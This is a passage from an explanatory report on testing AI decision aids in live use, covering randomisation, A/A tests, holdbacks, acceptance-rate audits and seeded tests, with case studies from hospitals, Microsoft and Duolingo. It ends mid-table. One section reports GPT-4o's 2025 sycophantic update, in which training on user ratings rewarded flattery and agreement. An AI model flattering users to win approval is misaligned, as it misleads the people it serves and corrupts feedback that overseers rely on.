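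The gun storage trial covered 47,307 visits, or almost 1,600 per clinic. If ρ was 0.05 there too, those visits provided only as much information as about 590 independent ones. That was enough to detect a difference of 27 percentage points, but not one of 5 points.

The team has to weigh the design effect against contamination. If the clinics randomise patients and doctors carry half of the new version's benefit over into their control cases, the measured effect is halved and the test needs four times as many patients. Randomising doctors requires 5.45 times as many, so randomising patients still takes fewer patients to find out whether the new version has any effect. The two designs need the same number when doctors carry over about 57% of the benefit. But with half of the benefit carried over, randomising patients would show only half of the true effect, and the team would have no way of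 knowing that.

### Assignment and its checks

Each doctor has to get the same version of the decision aid throughout the test. If the software assigned versions at random at every login, each doctor would soon have used both. The usual solution is a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software applies it to the doctor's identifier combined with the name of the test, and doctors whose number falls in the lower half of the range get the new version. Including the test's name splits the doctors differently in each experiment, so the same doctors are not always grouped together.

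Before the real test, the team can run an A/A test, in which both groups get identical versions. Any difference must come from chance or from a fault in the system. A single A/A test is weak evidence, because 5% of such tests should reach statistical significance even when everything works. The team can get stronger evidence with less effort from old records, by splitting last year's doctors at random 1,000 times, analysing each split as if it were an experiment, and counting how many come out significant.

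About 50 of the 1,000 A/A comparisons should show a statistically significant difference by chance. If the analyst forgets that patients come in groups and treats all 9,000 as independent, about 400 will in this example. The A/A test would expose the mistake before it could produce a false success.

During the test, the team should check that the group sizes match the planned ratio. If the software randomised 9,000 patients evenly, the two groups would typically differ by about 95, the square root of 9,000. A split at least as uneven as 4,650 to 4,350 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The most likely explanation for such a split is that one version is losing cases, for instance because it loads slowly and some visits are never logged. The missing cases are seldom random, so the team should find the fault before it reads any results.

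The check must count the units the team randomised. The Thai sepsis trial described earlier randomised groups of patients, which vary in size, so its uneven totals of 256 patients with the alert and 318 without are not a concern. A gap that large would be suspicious (P ≈ 0.01) if patients had been randomised one at a time.

### Release, analysis and decision

A staged release limits the damage if the new version has a serious fault. The clinics might give the new version to 10% of the doctors for a week, check crashes and guardrail metrics, and then raise the share to 50%.

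Combining the stages into one total can produce a false result. Suppose that in a bad week for infections, 20% of 1,000 patients return feeling worse, and 100 of the 1,000 are in the new group. The following week, 10% of another 1,000 return, and 500 of the 1,000 are in the new group. The version makes no difference in either week, but the combined return rate is 11.7% with the new version and 16.4% with the old one, because most of the new group's patients came in the better week. Comparing the groups within each week avoids this error.

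The main analysis should compare everyone in their randomly assigned groups, including doctors who never opened the new version, because dropping them would undo the randomisation. The analysis must also allow for the design effect. It should wait until the planned end of the test, because stopping as soon as the results look good raises the risk of a false alarm. A test of a few weeks cannot show how doctors will behave once the novelty has worn off.

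The team should agree on the decision rule before it sees the data. For example, it might launch the new version if the confidence interval for the change in prescriptions lies entirely below zero and no guardrail has failed. If the interval runs from −1 to +1 point, the new version makes little difference and the team can keep the simpler one. An interval from −10 to +8 points is consistent with a large drop or a large rise, so the team has to decide whether a larger test is worth running.

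### NYU Langone's influenza alert

In one example of these steps, Austrian and colleagues tested alert designs in live use at NYU Langone, where the number of alerts in the records system had grown from 13 to 117 in five years. They set safety metrics before each launch. Both alerts they describe are rule-based, with no machine learning. Their tests are a good guide to the procedure, but users may respond differently to an AI model, whose advice can be wrong in less predictable ways.

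The influenza alert popped up when a nurse recorded a patient's answers to the flu screening questions, and reappeared with later entries until someone ordered the vaccine or the patient was no longer eligible. Nurses accepted it 2% of the time. Interviews showed that many of them believed they needed a doctor's signature. The team therefore tested a new version, which stated that nurses could order the vaccine themselves, by randomising patients between the two wordings for five weeks.

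| Version | Patients | Firings per patient per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the test | 8,296 | 23.0 |
| Original, in the A/B test | 2,025 | 23.6 |
| New wording, in the A/B test | 2,039 | 23.1 |
| No "dismiss" button | 8,777 | 8.4 |
| More ways to postpone, fewer hospital units | 1,952 | 7.3 |

The new wording made almost no difference (P = 0.52). The 95% interval, calculated from the P value, runs from about one more firing a day to two fewer. Because the team randomised patients, one nurse could see both versions on the same day, and Austrian and colleagues suspect that this reduced the difference. A nurse who learned from one patient's alert that she needed no signature would know it for the next patient too. But such contamination would have reduced firings in both groups, and neither had fewer than the 23.0 recorded before the test.

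After the failure, the team looked more closely at the design and found that nurses who clicked "dismiss" did not realise the alert would return with their next entry. The third version had no "dismiss" button, so nurses had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not ordering it. The number of alerts fell by 64%. The fourth version removed the alert from units such as the post-surgery recovery room and let nurses postpone it when the timing was wrong.

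The team did not randomise these redesigns because it saw no real uncertainty about whether they would work and did not want half of the nurses to wait for relief. It was right about the number of firings, which had stayed near 23 for months before falling to 8. A change of season could not plausibly explain that drop.

The vaccination rate at discharge was 90.8% during the A/B test, 87.7% with the third version and 89.0% with the fourth. The three-point fall between the test and the third version is too large to be chance in groups of this size. But the A/B test ran from February to April and the third version from September to December, so the fall may reflect the season. Xie and colleagues write that the redesigns reduced the number of alerts without lowering vaccine orders, a claim that a control group could have tested.

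The team could have given every nurse the new version within a few weeks and still had a comparison by randomizing the order in which the wards got it. This would have been worth the trouble because the redesign could affect both the nurses' workload and the patients' vaccinations, and the team was confident mainly about the workload.

### NYU Langone's tobacco alert

The tobacco alert appeared when a doctor at an outpatient practice opened the record of a smoker who had not been counselled in the past three months. Doctors accepted it by recording a counselling session, prescribing treatment or referring the patient to a telephone quit line. The team wrote three messages. One pointed out how much the practice could earn from counselling, one stressed the quality of care, and one called counselling an institutional priority. The team randomised practices into three groups and ran three rounds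 of four to five weeks each over eight months. The table shows the share of displayed alerts that doctors accepted.

| Group | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 27% (financial) | 24% (financial, images) | 24% (financial, no images) |
| B | 21% | 21% (quality of care) | 19% (quality of care, images) | 18% (financial, two images) |
| C | 21% | 25% (institutional) | 24% (institutional, images) | 20% (financial, one image) |

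The team began with simple statistical tests that treat every alert as independent. By these tests, the gap between groups B and C in round 1 is far too large to be chance, but so is the gap between groups A and B before round 1, when every practice had the same alert. The simple analysis therefore failed what was in effect an A/A test.

The team had not checked the baselines beforehand and noticed the problem only when the results looked odd. It then switched to a multilevel model, which gives each practice its own starting level. The results are odds ratios, which compare two messages by their odds of acceptance (the share of alerts accepted divided by the share not accepted). A ratio of 1 means no difference. In round 1, the quality message had an odds ratio of 0.90 relative to the institutional one, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.63. If doctors accept the institutional message 25%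 of the time, the interval corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 14% to 35% for the quality message. The other comparisons were just as imprecise, and none of the three rounds showed a significant difference.

Xie and colleagues see such null results as useful, because a health system can drop an idea early and spend the money elsewhere. That is fair for the influenza wording, where the interval excludes any large benefit. But the tobacco intervals are so wide that the test could have missed a useful message. The test also had no group that kept the original alert, so it could not show whether any of the messages improved on that alert.

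During the test, the health system merged some practices and closed others. The team had randomised by practice, but the software reported results by department, so staff had to match the two by hand. Austrian and colleagues now check baselines before they randomise. They also recommend randomising at the level at which the software reports data, and within groups of related practices.

### Phishing reports at Microsoft

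Security analysts similarly have to find the real attacks among the suspicious emails that employees report, most of which are harmless. Microsoft offers an AI agent that labels each reported email as malicious or not and gives a reason. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the company's own test, in which 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails. A control group saw the emails in random order. An informed group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had labelled malicious placed first. A blind group saw the emails in the same order, with no mention of AI.

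The analysts in this study judged previously reported emails in a survey program and had no real attack to stop, so it was not an A/B test in a live system. The researchers knew the correct answers and could plant errors, which a company would not do in a live system that protects it. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected, so the researchers gave each analyst one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one attack that the agent had supposedly cleared.

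Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assuming that they review only the emails the agent flags and that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent caught all 11 real attacks, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about a quarter. If the agent catches 80% of attacks, 80% of its alarms are correct, and 20% of emails are malicious, the factor drops to 3.1. Comparison with the blind group shows that about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the agent's verdicts and reasons.

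The planted errors had a large effect. Analysts in the informed group missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts gain little from looking at cleared emails and should skip them, which is how the product already works. But an analyst who skips them misses every attack among them, and for cleared emails the agent is then fully automated and no longer a decision aid.

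A company could check this trade-off in live use by sending analysts a random sample of cleared emails without the agent's verdict. Such checks matter more as the tool spreads to new work. Microsoft has extended the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, which Bono's experiment did not cover.

### Deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas

Hospitals often launch a tool everywhere and compare results from before and after the launch. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score that the records software updates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. When a patient reaches the highest risk category, the software alerts a rapid response team. In a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch, according to Rutgers Health's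 *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The response teams saw patients in 37.5% of hospital stays, up from 25.3%.

A 4.5-point fall in deaths would matter far more than fewer clicks on a flu alert, but the evidence of cause and effect is weaker because the researchers compared periods and did not assign patients or hospitals at random. After adjusting for patients' risk, they report 18% lower odds of death. The raw percentages imply 24%, so adjusting for measured differences between patients removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Unmeasured differences may explain more of it.

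The hospitals changed several other things too. A senior doctor at RWJBarnabas told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the health system had organised its response teams to keep a full team available around the clock. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a note from an American association of nursing leaders, also lists a sepsis alert and a new review of patient deaths. The health system was also finishing its move to Epic's records software when it began validating the index in 2023, Becker's Hospital Review reports. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the researchers credit the combination of staff training, alerts and response teams. Their study supports that combination but cannot show how much the score contributed.

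The makeup of the high-risk group may also have changed. If nurses measured vital signs more often after the launch, the score would have caught more brief episodes of abnormal readings, and more patients who were not very ill would have entered the group. Its death rate would then have fallen even if no patient had done any better.

RWJBarnabas tried the tool at one hospital and then rolled it out to the other ten. It could have randomised the order in which those ten received it and compared hospitals that already had the alert with those still waiting. If a hospital cannot randomise, a regression discontinuity design is often better than a before-and-after comparison. This design compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who are almost equally ill but get no alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical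 Deterioration* used it to study the same index in four units of one hospital. Its results apply only to patients near the threshold, so the design cannot show whether the alert helps the sickest patients.

Randomised tests of such alerts are feasible. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, describes one that assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a different warning system. That system uses machine learning on nurses' notes. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients. This result makes it more plausible that early warnings save lives, but it does not validate the Epic score because the two systems rely on different data.

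### The holdback

After a successful test, a team usually gives the new version to everyone and loses its comparison group, unless it keeps a holdback, a group that does not get the new version. The software should keep running in shadow mode for the holdback, recording its warnings without showing them, so that the analyst can still compare only the cases that triggered a warning.

The size of the holdback determines what it can detect. For two groups of unequal size, the rule of thumb becomes:

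smallest detectable effect = √(8 × variance × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 eligible cases per quarter and withholds the tool from 5% of them, or 500 cases. For an outcome that occurs in about half of cases, the hospital can detect an effect of about 6.5 percentage points after one quarter and about 3 points after a year. A 20% holdback would detect an effect of 3.5 points within a quarter, but four times as many patients would go without the tool. A small holdback can therefore confirm that a large benefit persists, but it will miss a slow decline for months.

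Choosing the unit is harder than in the original test. Five percent of 100 doctors is five doctors, and one unusual prescriber among them could swing the result. Withholding the tool from individual cases avoids this, but by then every doctor has worked with the tool, so contamination is at its worst. A hospital system with many sites can instead leave a few wards without the tool and change which wards these are every few months. Staff who have just lost the tool will keep some of the habits they learned with it, so the analyst should leave out the first weeks after each change.

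Withholding a tool that has been shown to save lives is hard to justify, and an ethics committee may not allow it. The hospital can still test each upgrade by leaving a small group on the previous version. That comparison shows whether each new version improves on the last, but not whether the tool is still better than no tool.

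## What does an acceptance rate show, and what does it hide?

The acceptance rate is the easiest number to get once an AI decision aid is live. The software can count each day how many of the displayed recommendations users followed, without a control group or a wait for outcomes. But the rate includes good and bad advice alike, so a team needs to know which advice users accepted before it can interpret the rate.

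### The four cases

Advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or rejects it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Correct decision | Mistake (under-reliance) |
| Wrong advice | Mistake (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 800 of them right, and users follow 750. Three very different groups of users could produce this acceptance rate of 75%:

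| Users | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only right advice | 750 | 0 | 200 | 950 |
| Follow advice indiscriminately | 600 | 150 | 50 | 650 |
| Fall for every wrong recommendation | 550 | 200 | 0 | 550 |

The indiscriminate users would have done better to accept everything, which would have given them 800 correct decisions. The discerning users made 150 more correct decisions than the software.

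The first section described a person's accuracy with an AI using two numbers, *r* and *s*. For yes-or-no decisions, *r* is the share of right advice that users follow and *s* the share of wrong advice that they reject. If *a* is the accuracy of the AI, then

acceptance rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so even a team that knows *a* exactly cannot work out *r* and *s* from the acceptance rate. It can only set limits on them. If users had followed 950 of the 1,000 recommendations, at least 150 of those must have been wrong. If they had followed 300, they must have rejected at least 500 right ones. Between these extremes, the rate reveals little about how well users tell right advice from wrong. Users who accept 80% of the advice, the same share that is right, could be getting every decision right, or they could be accepting at random and getting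 680 right.

### Auditing accepted and rejected advice

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. To measure it, experts have to judge a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations, preferably without knowing what the user did. The Saudi pharmacists described earlier checked only overrides, so they could find good advice that doctors had rejected but not bad advice that doctors had followed.

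Suppose experts audit 100 of the 750 accepted recommendations and 100 of the 250 rejected ones. They find that 92 of the accepted and 44 of the rejected recommendations were right. Scaled up to the full piles, the figures are:

| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 690 | 110 | 800 |
| Wrong advice | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Users followed 690 of 800 right recommendations (86%) and rejected 140 of 200 wrong ones (70%). They made 830 correct decisions, 30 more than the software would have made alone. Without the scaling, the two rates would be 68% and 88%, and users would look too sceptical.

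The 70% is the less certain figure because it depends on only eight mistakes found in a sample of 100 accepted recommendations. That result is consistent with about 30 to 110 wrong recommendations among all 750 that users accepted, so users may have rejected anywhere from about 55% to just over 80% of the wrong advice. The experts should therefore spend most of their time reviewing accepted advice.

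Even a good result may owe little to the aid, because a user who already agreed with the advice did not rely on it. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), collect measures that use the decision a person made before seeing the advice. Suppose the software had asked for a first answer in the same 1,000 cases:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
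| Right | Right | 620 | 620 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which users switched to the right answer, here 70 of 180, or 39%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which users kept their answer, here 140 of 160, or 88%. The acceptance rate is still 75%, but the advice changed only 90 decisions, 70 of them for the better. The 86% does not show that these users are much better at resisting bad advice than at learning from good advice.

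Campagner and colleagues applied such measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence varied widely between studies. In the MRI study, the odds that a doctor kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that correct advice led a doctor to fix one.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the aid's advice takes time, and the extra thought may itself improve their decisions, so a hospital might do it only in a random sample of cases. A quicker check is to run the aid in shadow mode for a control group, with its advice hidden, and count how often the group's decisions match the advice.

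### Advice that people adapt

In a sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, 228 doctors chose the AI's recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 8.0% of the time when they did not. So about 8 points of the acceptance rate would have been there without the tool.

Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, combining fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure, and many doctors moved towards the recommendation without adopting it. They might give the suggested amount of fluid but change the drugs. When the advice was good, the share who chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from the recommended one, fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, as doctors moved to the recommended treatment or elsewhere. When the advice was poor, the share rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, although that rise could be chance (P = 0.09). Of the doctors who saw a recommendation, 33.2% chose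 a neighbouring treatment. Counting these choices as acceptances raises the rate from 27% to 60%. Counting them as overrides would miss many of the cases in which the AI probably helped, because with poor advice the neighbouring treatments were far more often optimal than those further away.

The doctors did not distinguish between good and bad recommendations when deciding which to follow. The format of the advice also mattered. Two other groups saw either a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid. The researchers had expected these formats to leave doctors more room to think, but the two groups made optimal choices 47.9% and 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for doctors who saw a single recommendation. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose those treatments 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%, which an acceptance rate would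 have counted as success.

When advice is a number, such as a dose or a credit limit, an analyst can measure partial acceptance with the *weight of advice*, which is the change in the user's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the user's first estimate. If a user first thinks of a credit limit of €4,000, sees a recommendation of €6,000 and settles on €4,500, the weight of advice is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25.

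### Buttons, defaults and compulsory pop-ups

Screen layout can change the acceptance rate without changing what users think of the advice. Suppose 40% of users click whichever button closes the window fastest, and the rest read the advice and accept half of it. The acceptance rate is 70% if the fastest button is "accept" and 30% if it is "dismiss".

A pre-ticked box also inflates acceptance, because the user must act to refuse. This probably happened with the kidney disease alert's test orders, most of which doctors never signed. A pop-up that blocks the screen until the user responds makes people who would have ignored the advice accept or reject it. The number of responses goes up, but many of the new ones come from users who want to get back to their work.

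Clinicians tend to dislike defaults that decide for them. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians pairs of mock alerts about a choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred the alert that required them to opt in to the change over the one that required them to opt out. This shows which alert staff would welcome, but not how they would behave. The paired alerts also differed in wording, so the default may not fully explain the preference. A live A/B test could randomise the default alone, and a team could then audit both groups. If the opt-out version raises acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, it has made clinicians accept more advice without helping them judge it.

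A badly worded button can also mix up two questions. ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes a screen that asked exam proctors whether detected headphones were a violation. If the candidate was wearing a hearing aid, the software had correctly detected something in the ear, but the fair answer was "no", which the system recorded as a detector error. Asking separately whether the detection was correct and whether there was a violation would avoid this. The talk also recommends recording any edits users make after accepting a suggestion, since accepting a suggestion and rewriting it a minute later is closer to an override.

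### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Users who accept wrong advice may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. But they might have made the same mistake without advice, so measuring the bias requires a control group that judges the same cases unaided. Compared with such a group in Bono's phishing experiment, automation bias added about 29 percentage points to the share of attacks that analysts missed when the decision aid had wrongly cleared them.

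Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many, leads users to reject correct advice or never open it. A low acceptance rate alone does not prove alert fatigue, because other problems, such as the confusing "dismiss" button on NYU Langone's influenza alert, can also lower the rate. A hospital could test for fatigue by randomly giving some doctors a higher warning threshold that halves the number of warnings they see, then comparing how often each group acts on the warnings that both thresholds produce. If the doctors who see fewer warnings act on these shared warnings more often, the extra warnings were causing fatigue in the other group.

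Advice can also change which mistakes people make while their accuracy stays about the same. Suppose two fraud analysts each review 100 fraudulent and 100 honest payments. The first flags 80 of the fraudulent payments and 20 of the honest ones, and the second flags 90 and 34. The first is right about 80% of the payments and the second about 78%, but the second wrongly flags 14 more honest payments.

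Signal detection theory separates an analyst's skill from the amount of evidence he or she demands. If *H* is the share of real cases that a person flags (80% for the first analyst) and *F* the share of harmless ones (20%), then

sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. The two analysts are almost equally good at telling fraud from honest payments (*d′* = 1.68 and 1.69), but the second needs less evidence to flag a payment (the criterion is −0.43, compared with 0 for the first).

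Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a shift in an online experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI. Others saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without further information, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19, and by 0.34 if they came with explanations. The group with only exploration tools had about the same criterion as people with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a recommendation alone. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle improved participants' performance but had no effect on their criterion.

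Whether the shift is harmful depends on the work. The participants started out very cautious, with a baseline criterion of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. That might help in cancer screening, where a miss does more harm than a second look, but do harm in exam proctoring. Each person made only 20 judgments, so the estimates of individual thresholds are rough.

A larger experiment shows how an average can hide opposite results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 people to judge whether each of 30 statements was true, after showing them the AI's estimate of the probability. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They were right 62% of the time when the AI put the probability at 50%, well above chance, but when it was below 33% or above 69%,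 they would have been right more often by copying the AI.

The main reason was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. Spending less time is sensible when the AI is certain, but the participants who did so did not then defer to it. A team can check its own records for this pattern by calculating acceptance rates separately for high-confidence and low-confidence advice.

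Agarwal and colleagues then predicted the results of other ways of dividing the work, and a second experiment came within 1.6 points of each prediction. The best option was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people. They predicted that showing people the AI's estimates for those cases would add only 0.3 points. The participants were members of the public working with a 2024 model, GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers estimate that the best mix of people and AI would hardly beat the AI alone on this task.

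### Seeded tests

An audit needs experts to work out the right answer afterwards, but in a seeded test, a team slips cases with a known answer into ordinary work and sees what people do with them. The team can plant wrong advice to measure whether users still check it, and real threats to measure whether users still notice them.

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, ran such a test at Duolingo, which runs an online English exam that universities use for admission. The company's software analyses candidates' typing rhythm and flags signs that they are copying a prepared text. A proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the flag. The researchers picked 170 past sessions in which the software had raised no flag and proctors had found no cheating, added false flags, and mixed them into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The candidates already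 had their certified scores, so the false flags could not affect their results.

Proctors rejected only 50% of the false flags. Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines, which had listed irregular typing as supporting evidence even though typing had triggered the flags. Under the new version, proctors were to look for signs such as an external resource and drop the flag if the video showed nothing suspicious. In a second test with 170 other sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the false flags.

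The software wrongly flags about 1% of honest candidates, or 100 in every 10,000. If proctors treat those flags as they treated the planted ones, they will uphold 50 of the 100 under the old guidelines and 29 under the new. The real figures may be higher, because the researchers took the planted cases from sessions that looked harmless to the software, while a real false alarm comes from a session with something odd about it.

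Rejections of genuine flags also rose, from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues see a possible trade-off, in which more caution lets more cheats through. But some genuine flags are false alarms too. If 18% of them were, and proctors rejected these as often as the planted ones and upheld all the others, the rejection rate would have risen from 9.0% to 12.8%. So the rise could have happened even if the guidelines let no additional cheats through. Only confirmed cases of cheating could show whether more cheats got through, and the study had none.

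The test also found differences between groups of candidates that an overall rate would not have shown. Under the old guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of false flags against American, Canadian and French candidates, 40% of those against Indian candidates and 18% of those against Chinese candidates. Under the new guidelines, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 candidates per test, so the percentages are uncertain. The two tests were also five months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the improvement.

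Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Bombs and guns are so rare in real luggage that security screeners may stop expecting them, and people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a screener who misses the weapon gets a message saying so. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners with a low detection rate for retraining, and they must pass a test before they resume work. The method measures vigilance rather than reliance, because these screeners were not deciding whether to follow AI advice. Still, its decades of use have shown what a seeded test needs.

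First, it needs many cases per person. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the differences between screeners that reflects skill and not luck. It took about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for an individual call for at least 0.8. If a test with reliability *r₁* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is

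*r₂* = *k* × *r₁* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r₁*)

Testing with 200 images would give a reliability of about 0.82, and 30 images only 0.41. A company that plants 30 false flags a year per proctor can therefore judge the team as a whole but should not rank the proctors. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, because most screeners came to find nearly all the threats and their scores became too similar to tell them apart easily.

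Second, the planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They found visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of the images. The share was 65% among images projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners may learn to spot these flaws instead of the weapons.

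Screeners' scores on projected images are still related to their real performance. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for projected images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the smuggler. But screeners caught a smaller share of real items than of projected ones, so a 90% score on projected images does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

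Duolingo can plant wrong advice more safely than most workplaces because it reviews sessions after the exam is over. A hospital cannot safely show a doctor a false recommendation for a current patient. It can use closed cases in training sessions, though doctors will then know they are being tested, or it can audit the errors the aid makes on its own.

### When users prefer the worse version

People also follow advice because of who gives it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large German savings bank, in which customers received money to invest in personal loans. After making a first choice, each customer randomly received advice from an AI alone, advice from a banker working with the AI, or the banker's AI-assisted advice presented as purely human. The bankers changed some of the AI's recommendations, but this did not affect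 their average quality. Customers still followed the joint advice more than the AI's, especially for risky loans, and about as much as advice they believed to be purely human. A further online experiment suggests that the banker's involvement made the advice seem more trustworthy but not more accurate.

In this case customers earned more by following the advice because it was good. The same trust would have made them follow bad advice more often. A bank that ran an A/B test with acceptance as its main metric would prefer the version with the banker whether the advice was good or bad.

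OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tested the update with a small share of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage all seemed favourable. Offline tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests required before a launch measured excessive agreement. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it. The company finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

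The ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new training signal, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept the flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. So the A/B test measured the model partly by the kind of rating that its training had rewarded. A larger test would have made the favourable result more certain but would not have corrected this problem.

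A decision aid can get into the same loop if its developer trains it on recommendations that users accepted and then reports a rising acceptance rate as progress. Wrong advice that users accepted goes into the training data as correct, and the next version gives more of it. Audited cases break the loop because experts judge the advice regardless of whether users liked it. OpenAI now says it will block a launch if testers find problems such as hallucination or deception, even when A/B results look good. A team testing a decision aid can do this by setting a guardrail metric before the test, such as the share of wrong recommendations that users follow, and stopping any version that raises it, however popular that version is.

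## Do better decisions lead to better results for the people concerned?

Even when an audit shows that people decide better with an AI decision aid, the patients or customers may be no better off, because many mistakes do no harm and many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Penda Health's AI Consult is a rare tool for which researchers have used random assignment to test the effects on both decisions and patients, in the same network of clinics and within a few months. A study of its 2025 rollout mainly measured clinicians' decisions, and a trial published in 2026 measured patients' outcomes.

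### Clinicians' decisions in the 2025 rollout

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Because the clinics serve different populations, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians within each clinic. Some left before the rollout began, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. All were clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

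Penda tracked the rollout with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that end with an unresolved serious warning. When AI Consult finds a serious problem, it shows a red pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the notes unchanged. If the clinician changes the notes, the model reviews them again and usually returns yellow or green. A visit counts as left in red if the last review of any part of it, such as the diagnosis or the treatment, was red.

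The rate of unresolved red warnings began at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, for whom it ran in shadow mode. Penda's managers read a selection of the warnings, found them generally sound, and concluded that the problem was that clinicians weren't acting on them. From March, experienced users coached their colleagues, and Penda told each clinician with the tool their own rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell to 20% in that group and stayed near 40% in the other. Not everybody responded to the coaching, and the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

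A falling left-in-red rate means that clinicians met the model's criteria more often, but they may not have treated patients better. So 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 meaning a clinically meaningful error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, later rated the visits using the same instructions. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

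| Type of error | Physicians, first month | Physicians, main period | GPT-4.1, main period | o3, main period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
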